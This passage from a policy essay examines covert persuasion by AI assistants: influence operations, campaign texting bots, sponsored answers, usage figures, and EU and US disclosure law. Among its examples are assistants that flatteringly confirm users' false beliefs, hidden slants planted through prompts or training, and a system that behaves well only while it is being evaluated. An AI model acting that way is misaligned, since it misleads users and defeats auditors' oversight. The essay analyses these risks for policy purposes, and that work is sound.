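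OpenAI could investigate both campaigns because the operators had typed details of their work into ChatGPT. The Russians used it mostly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A group that runs a freely available model on its own computers leaves OpenAI no such record, so OpenAI's reports probably over-represent careless operators.

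OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 on its Breakout Scale. It described one campaign at the low end of category 2 as active on several platforms, with little evidence that real people picked up its content. The Russian campaign scored 5, the highest rating OpenAI had given, and the Iranian articles scored 4. The scale measures how far a story spreads more than whether people believe it. A government's denial is good evidence that officials thought a rumour had spread, but it also gives people a reason to stop believing the rumour.

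The Russians' own reports are unreliable because they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, much as the KGB may have exaggerated the success of its AIDS story to its allies. Most campaigns do less well. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) examined a Chinese operation that tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, and found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts. OpenAI says that among the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. AI made parts of the work easier, but the operators still needed others who already had an audience.

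### Campaigns that text voters

Chatbots that openly try to persuade voters are now an ordinary product. In the 2026 American midterms, campaigns used them to text voters, usually after a person had written the first message. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns load the chatbots with approved material and use them to record what voters care about and, in some cases, to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a candidate in West Virginia, used one although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

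People who receive a campaign's text can usually tell its purpose, but they may not know that AI is involved. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose the use of AI in the first message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that clients of the companies supplying the technology are reluctant to talk about it, partly because they don't know how voters will react. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people think worse of a campaign for using AI, which suggests that this caution is sensible.

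NPR's figures also give a rare estimate of reach. One supplier, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. If each text went to a different person and every conversation moved opinion by 13 points on a 100-point scale, as in the contest with champion debaters, the average opinion among everyone texted would move by about 0.13 of a point, which is too small for any poll to detect.

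The true effect is probably smaller still. The supplier says that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, so most conversations are short. Another supplier, Convos, advises clients to have their chatbots open with a sentence and a question. In the experiments, AI gained its advantage over people by writing long messages full of facts, and a text message has little room for facts. But some people apparently text with these chatbots for hours, and a campaign can use what voters say to improve its other advertising. The suppliers' figures don't measure how people voted.

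### Advertisements beside the answer

Advertising is the other open use, and the main concern is whether payment affects the answer. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It placed them below the answer, separated from it and marked as sponsored. OpenAI said the advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would be kept away from conversations about health and politics. In Google's search engine, advertisements marked "Sponsored" can appear within an AI-written response as well as around it. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would not carry advertisements.

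The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests why this separation matters. Sponsored books gained little from being listed first but a great deal from being praised by a chatbot, even when the sponsorship was labelled. A labelled ad below an independent answer is more like a top place in the list than like the chatbot's praise. The danger would come from an assistant that wrote its recommendations to suit the advertiser. Users have only the company's word that this isn't happening, because a label doesn't show them what the answer would have been without the sponsor.

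### How often politics comes up

An assistant can slant answers about an election only if people ask about it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published three weeks before the vote, gives figures from 250,000 conversations in one week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day.

| Subject | Share of US Claude conversations in a week before the election | Share on Election Day |
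|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | Not given |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | Not given |

Participants in the basic income trial held about eight conversations a week. At the rates in the first column, a person with that many conversations would discuss politics in the broad sense about once every two weeks, but elections only about once every six months. The two smallest figures are rough because they are based on at most about 25 and 5 conversations in the sample. The figures also come from a company reporting on its own product, which people use heavily for programming, so the rates for ChatGPT may differ.

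The tenfold rise by Election Day weakens the argument that people talk to assistants about elections too rarely for a slant to matter. Most of those users wanted facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters have fewer existing opinions about these contests and see less advertising from either side. If a company wanted to influence a vote covertly, a ballot measure on rent caps would be a better target than the presidential race.

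### Distorted beliefs that nobody ordered

The largest study of harm in real conversations with an assistant found mostly agreement with users and little sign of persuasion towards the company's goals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or returning to express regret.

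| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so its figure for distorted actions can be higher than the figure for severe potential. Sharma and colleagues expect these figures to be too low because people who regret following an assistant's advice seldom return to say so.

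At the rate for beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 cases daily. That is far more than the 1,532 comments posted on Reddit in four months, although a distorted belief about a neighbour and a changed opinion on public policy do different kinds of harm.

Typically, a user proposed the idea and Claude confirmed it. Some users said organised stalkers were following them, and Claude treated coincidences as proof. Others asked whether a partner was a narcissist, and Claude gave a firm diagnosis after hearing only one side. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports Anthropic's point that users were not passive victims, because they asked for these answers and usually accepted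 them.

An assistant that agrees with everyone is a borderline case in which nobody intended the bias. It pushes people further in whatever direction they were already going, so it would affect a society differently from a secret instruction. Average opinion might hardly change even as people with opposing views became surer of them. Sponsor disclosure would not reveal this bias, because no sponsor gains from it.

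Users' ratings would not reveal the problem either, because conversations with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. The Decoder reports that approval fell below average once people had acted on advice that did not fit their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them stayed satisfied. The problem also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, though Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had changed or different people had started giving ratings.

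The study is not evidence that covert steering is rare. The classifier judged each conversation separately, so it would probably have rated a true but one-sided remark as accurate if the remark fitted the subject. It was also a Claude model, and might miss a slant that it shared with the assistant it was checking. In validation, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

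### Why laboratory effects are hard to find in the world

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI persuades better than the best human experts, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. He thinks AI's skill at winning debates does not carry over to the wider world because an AI cannot make people listen. Linch reaches a similar conclusion about ability, placing current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense. He gives more weight to AI's apparently low impact in the world than to the experiments.

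The Reddit accounts are a small exception to "no evidence". More importantly, the experiments predict effects too small to notice in polls or election results, which would look normal whether or not the laboratory findings were right. The calculation for campaign texts used the full laboratory effect and still gave only 0.13 of a point. In the basic income trial, hidden steering moved a yes-or-no vote by about 1 percentage point, while an ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of about 3.

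The record is evidence against the much stronger claim that AI is already swinging public opinion by ten points or more on major issues, because pollsters would notice a shift that large. Linch's lower estimate is also fair on his own definition of persuasion, which includes winning attention. It is less relevant to an assistant whose users have already asked it a question.

A further difficulty is that covert persuasion becomes harder to detect the better it works. The known examples are consistent with this, since none came to light because a user noticed that a plausible answer was slanted. Grok's remarks about South Africa were noticed because they were absurd, the Reddit accounts were exposed when their makers confessed, and the Russian centre was discovered because its operators used ChatGPT to write their internal reports.

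Covert persuasion is hard to observe, but that doesn't make a lack of observed cases evidence that it is happening. How much the lack of cases should lower our estimate depends on how likely auditors were to find covert persuasion if it existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular assistant is covertly steering its users, and auditors have found no sign of it. If auditors had a 90% chance of catching such steering by now, the estimate should fall to about 2%. If they had only a 10% chance, it should fall to about 18%.

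People seem likely to discover a crude instruction in a system prompt, given how quickly users found both of Grok's. They seem much less likely to discover a slight slant that comes from training, on a subject nobody has thought to test. Employees would still have to create such a slant and keep quiet about it, and the basic income trial suggests it might have very little effect in politics. A company would have more to gain from steering purchases, because hidden aims had large effects there in experiments and the company can measure the result in sales.

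The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) notes that known examples illustrate the risks without showing how effective AI influence is. The AI companies are best placed to find out. They could remove a suspected slant from the assistant for some users, then compare those users' later beliefs or purchases with those of other users. A company that was deliberately steering its users would have good reason to withhold the results, so outsiders would need access to the system or to conversations that users chose to share.

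## Disclosure rules and how far the evidence supports them

Most existing rules require a company to disclose something, usually that people are talking to a machine or that somebody paid for a message. Few laws give outsiders a right to inspect an assistant for covert persuasion.

### European law

Article 50 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* tells companies to read that exception narrowly and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 50 does not require anyone to reveal a chatbot's aim. It separately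 requires companies to tell people when software reads their emotions, but the Commission says that companies need not explain what the software is for.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and the resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban treat openness as a mark of lawful persuasion, which "explains the AI system's objectives and functioning". Under the guidelines, the ban also covers manipulation that a system learned in training without anyone intending it, unless the manipulation is incidental and the provider took precautions.

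Hidden political steering would rarely meet the harm threshold. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and they require a material effect on each individual. If an assistant very slightly shifts ten million people's views on rent caps, it may change a law without harming any one user enough to break the ban.

Consumer law requires less proof, since a regulator need only show that a commercial practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The guidelines cite a ruling by the EU's highest court that accurate information can still mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. EU law also forbids undisclosed payments for a higher place in search results. A company that hides a kettle maker's payment therefore runs a much greater legal risk than one that hides a political aim.

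The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires each political advertisement to carry a prominent label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and states which vote or legislation it concerns. A longer notice must state how much was spent and where the money came from. If an advertiser uses personal data to choose recipients, it must also explain which groups it targeted and whether it used AI to do so.

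Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend this law as a model but write that it does not govern chatbots. That may be too strong, because the law's definition covers messages spread "by any means", including those a party produces in-house, so a party's campaign chatbot seems to qualify. However, the rules suit finished advertisements, which a publisher can label and place in a public archive. They do not require anyone to disclose the instructions a chatbot uses to compose a new argument for each person. They also do not cover unintended political bias in a general assistant, since a message from anyone other than a political actor counts only if somebody designed it to influence a vote or a law.

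The AI Act partly fills this gap. It classes as high-risk those AI systems intended to influence how people vote, according to *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026). This classification brings duties to manage and document risks, but it covers only systems whose makers or users intend them for this purpose.

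### American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, promoters should disclose any link to a seller that customers would not expect and that would affect how much they trust the recommendation. Its 2015 guide to native advertising recommends plain labels such as "Ad", and warns that people may take "Sponsored by" to mean that a company funded the content without influencing it. In 2023, FTC staff applied the same principle to chatbots, writing that people should know if an answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. All of this concerns commerce, so it does not apply to an assistant that argues against rent caps for political reasons.

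State chatbot laws mostly require disclosure that the chatbot is not human. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Maine requires businesses to identify a chatbot that a reasonable consumer might take for a person, and Utah requires businesses to answer honestly when a customer clearly asks whether they are talking to one. New York requires providers of companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

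A Utah law on mental-health chatbots comes closest to requiring disclosure of a motive. If such a chatbot promotes a product during a conversation, it must identify the promotion as an advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or agreement behind it.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, party or company to register with the Justice Department, with some exemptions. They must also add a conspicuous statement to any material they distribute, naming themselves and their foreign client, and file a copy with the department. An American company that took a foreign government's money to slant its assistant would probably have to do the same, although no court has decided such a case.

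#### Whether a label suppresses speech

The Supreme Court considered this question in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The Justice Department had classed them as "political propaganda", the act's term at the time. Keene said that showing films classed this way would damage his reputation, and he submitted an opinion poll as evidence.

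The Court agreed that Keene had enough at stake to sue, but ruled against him by five votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the act banned nothing. It gave audiences more information about where a film came from, and Keene remained free to add any explanation he liked. The act's definition of "political propaganda" included accurate advocacy, and the words did not appear on the label. The dissenting justices replied that the public hears "propaganda" as an insult, however a statute defines it, so the government was discouraging people from showing the films. Congress replaced the term with "informational materials" in 1995.

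Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment partly supports both sides. Their card made people think worse of the campaign, so disclosure does harm speakers, as Keene feared. But the card was accurate, and people used it to judge the message, as Stevens expected. These findings favour neutral wording. A notice that a chatbot "argues for rent caps on behalf of the Tenants' Party" should be easier to defend than one warning that it "may manipulate you". American courts might still reject a broad rule. In 2018 the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that objected to notices California required, and gave states less room to compel statements that go beyond uncontroversial facts.

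### What companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already contained a rule against steering users towards the assistant's own agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, an earlier version also described refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda". This addition is useful because an assistant can steer people by what it leaves out.

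In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty covers what the model does as well as what it knows, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. Hidden steering conflicts with both values. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so the update probably changes little on this point.

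OpenAI's promise has limits. Other businesses build products on its models and direct them within boundaries OpenAI sets, so the user of a shopping app also depends on the shop's honesty. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that if the model is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The test is sensible but depends on the model recognising its own influence, which is least likely if the bias came from training. Public commitments like this also have some legal force in the United States, because the FTC can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception, but someone would first have to discover the breach.

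The table applies these rules and promises to the four invented cases from the start.

| Case | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A party's labelled chatbot argues for a rent cap | AI notice, and probably a political label naming the sponsor | AI notice in some states |
| A shopping assistant favours a kettle because its maker pays | AI notice and disclosure of the payment | Disclosure of the payment |
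| A general assistant has secret orders to oppose rent caps | AI notice; the political advertising law might apply | Foreign-agent label if a foreign client is behind it; otherwise mainly the company's own promises |
| A general assistant leans against rent caps by accident | AI notice | AI notice in some states |

The third case is the hardest for disclosure law because companies have the least clear duty to reveal the fact that matters most. Lawmakers could respond in at least six ways.

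### Identity disclosure

Disclosure laws put an AI label on every chatbot whose provider obeys them. The label had no measurable effect on persuasion in the British experiment, where nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Labels matter more when people cannot tell that a machine is involved, as with campaign text messages or the Reddit account that posed as a trauma counsellor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their result does not settle whether labels help in social media feeds, where readers may not know who or what wrote a post.

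People who run fake accounts have a strong incentive to omit the label, but a labelling law lets authorities punish them once they are caught, without having to prove that they changed anybody's mind. Labelling costs honest companies very little, so governments should keep the requirement, but they should not count on it to protect people from a chatbot with a hidden aim.

### Sponsor disclosure

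Sponsor disclosure covers advertisers, political parties and anyone else who pays for influence. Research on sponsored content supports using it for advertising, where disclosure lowers people's opinion of the brand on average. When researchers told people that the Russian government funds RT, it did little to make RT's political arguments less persuasive. Disclosure also fails when the company that runs the assistant has its own agenda, because users already know that company's name.

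Disclosure rules are also weak against front groups. Latin American readers who saw a label naming the Social Research Center would not have learned that Russians ran it. To prevent this, the EU's political advertising law requires disclosure of whoever ultimately controls the sponsor and makes sponsors responsible for the truth of their declarations. A domestic company that lies risks a fine, though that won't stop an intelligence service from lying.

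The strongest argument for disclosing sponsors is that it helps their opponents respond. Under the EU law, advertising firms must keep records for seven years and give information to journalists, researchers and rival politicians who ask. A tenants' union could then learn that landlords had paid for a campaign against rent caps, and answer it. Archiving private chats would invade users' privacy, so chatbot firms should instead file the chatbot's instructions and the sponsor's payments.

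The same law also shows how disclosure rules can hurt honest persuaders. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU before it took full effect. Google complained that the law's definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale. The loss was substantial. Bressanelli and Bernardi report that before the 2024 European elections, parties had paid about €9 million for more than 30,000 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which people saw about 90 million times. An opinion article in Euronews (2025) notes that the withdrawal also affects think tanks and charities. It did not affect covert campaigns, which never bought labelled advertisements. The companies may have had other reasons to leave. Still, a chatbot law with an equally vague definition could drive out open campaigns while leaving hidden ones in place.

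### Intent disclosure

The British card, which stated the chatbot's aim and quoted its instructions, roughly halved the chatbot's influence. No other disclosure has performed as well in an experiment with a chatbot. Such a card suits any chatbot that somebody has told to persuade, but not one that favors a view by accident, because there is no aim to state.

The protection from notices could weaken as people get used to them, as Europeans have with cookie banners. The British card was remembered by 79% of people, while only 17% recognised a labelled article as advertising. If the share who took in the notice fell from the first figure to the second, the average protection would fall by almost four-fifths. Lawmakers could slow the decline by requiring notices only for aims that users would not expect.

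Operators could also lie, for example by stating that an assistant "informs people about housing policy" while instructing it to oppose rent caps. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue for disclosures that are binding and open to audit. At a minimum, companies would have to keep every version of their instructions, much as political advertisers keep records. As in the adviser example, companies that ignore the rule altogether would benefit from others' honesty.

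The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure rules can also weaken honest persuasion. Suppose a health agency's chatbot would persuade 10,000 people to get a vaccine, and a disclosure notice halves that number. Then 5,000 fewer people would get vaccinated because of the rule, even if everything the chatbot said was true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a similar concern about governments that want to use chatbots to build support for their policies.

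The actual loss might be smaller, because an honest agency, unlike the campaign in the British experiment, would have no orders of concealment to reveal. Its notice could read, "The health service recommends this vaccine, and this assistant will explain why." Nobody has tested how people respond to wording like this. Lawmakers could exempt health agencies, but governments would then decide which of their own campaigns deserve the exemption. A fairer rule would require the full warning only when the operator's name does not make the aim clear, and would let every operator add its reasons, as the Supreme Court stressed that Keene could.

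### Publishing system prompts

Few users will read pages of instructions, so publishing them mainly helps journalists and auditors. Publication would have immediately exposed the line about Elon Musk and Donald Trump in Grok's instructions, and the passage on basic income in those used in the trial by Velez and colleagues.

A company required to publish its prompts can evade the rule by publishing one prompt and using another. Regulators could require the company to store the prompt used in each conversation, then check a sample against the published version. Thousands of businesses also write their own prompts for the same underlying model, and some of these prompts contain legitimate secrets, such as how a bank detects fraud. Businesses could file those prompts confidentially with a regulator instead of publishing them.

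Slant from training is the more serious gap, because it doesn't appear in the prompt. Publishing prompts would still make steering harder. One employee can add a line to a prompt in minutes, whereas retraining a model takes more work and usually involves colleagues who might object or leak.

### Independent tests for slant

Testing an assistant's answers can reveal slant, whatever caused it. Finke and Casper, for example, detected models' bias towards their makers without seeing the models' instructions. Testing also doesn't depend on users noticing a label or companies telling the truth.

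An auditor who suspects a particular topic has a manageable task. The steered assistant in the basic income trial raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If a comparable neutral assistant raises it in 1%, roughly 600 ordinary conversations with each would usually be enough to detect the difference, and software could run them in a day. But if the auditor doesn't know the topic and tests 1,000 possibilities, about 50 will look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor would then need to retest the suspicious topics with fresh conversations.

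A company could also make its assistant behave well only during tests. The Commission's guidelines describe an AI system that learns to recognise an evaluation and pauses its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. Auditors can make this harder by using accounts that look like ordinary customers', with varied histories and locations, but they may still miss a slant aimed at a small group of users. Salvi and colleagues warn that such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives and logs, so a right to inspect both would make outside tests much stronger.

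A test can show that two assistants answer questions about rent caps differently, but not which of them is neutral. If a regulator appointed by politicians had to decide which was neutral, it could punish answers those politicians disliked, as critics feared in the Missouri case. Regulators should therefore require companies to publish test results and explain large differences, and fine them only for secret instructions or false statements.

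### Outright bans

A ban makes most sense where disclosure has failed. In the e-book experiment, a warning and labels did little to reduce the chatbot's influence. Listing sponsored books first without praising them gave them only a small advantage. If shoppers responded similarly elsewhere, banning payment for a chatbot's praise would protect them far more than a label would, and sellers could still buy a marked place in the list.

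A political ban could be narrow too. It might forbid the company behind a general assistant from secretly instructing it to promote a view on a vote or a law. Investigators could prove a violation from documents and would not have to show, as they do under Article 5, that any user suffered significant harm. The ban would not apply to the honest health agency, because its aim is public.

Bans share the main weakness of disclosure rules, since people who already ignore the law will ignore a new one. A group that runs a free model on its own computers abroad has little to fear from a European fine. Broad bans also threaten lawful speech, because a general ban on persuasive AI would prohibit campaign chatbots that people can recognise and answer. Governments in the United States can ban misleading advertising, but they would struggle to defend a ban on political argument, so even a narrow ban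 on political persuasion might fail in court.

### A sample notice for a paid shopping assistant

A shop that sells kettles could show the following notice before its assistant's first recommendation, and a short reminder whenever the assistant compares brands. Brightwell is an invented manufacturer.

> Brightwell pays us when you buy its kettles. We have instructed this assistant to favour them, so be cautious about its praise for Brightwell and its criticism of other brands. You can read the instructions, or compare all our kettles by price, size and boiling time.

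Unlike the labels in the e-book experiment, the notice warns shoppers about criticism of rival products and offers a quick way to choose without the assistant's advice.

The draft has a loophole because slant can also come from training. A shop could train its assistant on past sales until the assistant learned to push whichever kettle earned the most commission, and then truthfully say that it had given no instruction. The wording "We have set up this assistant to favour them" would cover both instructions and training. It would not cover a model that happens to favour famous brands without the shop's knowledge, but the shop could not disclose that anyway.

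Whether shoppers get used to the notice depends on how common such payments become. The notice is informative when only one manufacturer pays, but if they all do, shoppers will see a version of it each time and stop reading, and the names in it will no longer help them choose. The comparison table would then help them more than the notice.

A shop might also understate its instructions, for example by writing "favour" when it has told the assistant to push Brightwell as hard as possible. The link to the instructions makes this riskier for the shop, and the payments leave contracts and invoices that an inspector can check. A false statement is therefore easier to prove here than in politics, where an owner may slant an assistant out of conviction. The wording is useless against a fraudulent shop that shows no notice. Consumer groups would have to send test shoppers to see whether its assistant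 favours the brands that pay the shop.

The notice should not penalise honest shops much. A shop that earns the same commission on every kettle could say so, which might win it customers. Health agencies would not have to give the notice, since only a payment from a seller triggers it. A shop could still respond to the rule by making its assistant pushier, much as the advisers in the coin experiment became pushier themselves.

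Even a very good notice would leave a lot of influence in place. In the e-book experiment, instructing the assistant to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 27% to 61%. If a notice halved that increase, as the British card did for policy opinions, about 44% would still choose one. Removing the instructions would bring the share back to 27%. Lawmakers should therefore restrict paid persuasion within answers first, and use notices for any promotion they still permit.
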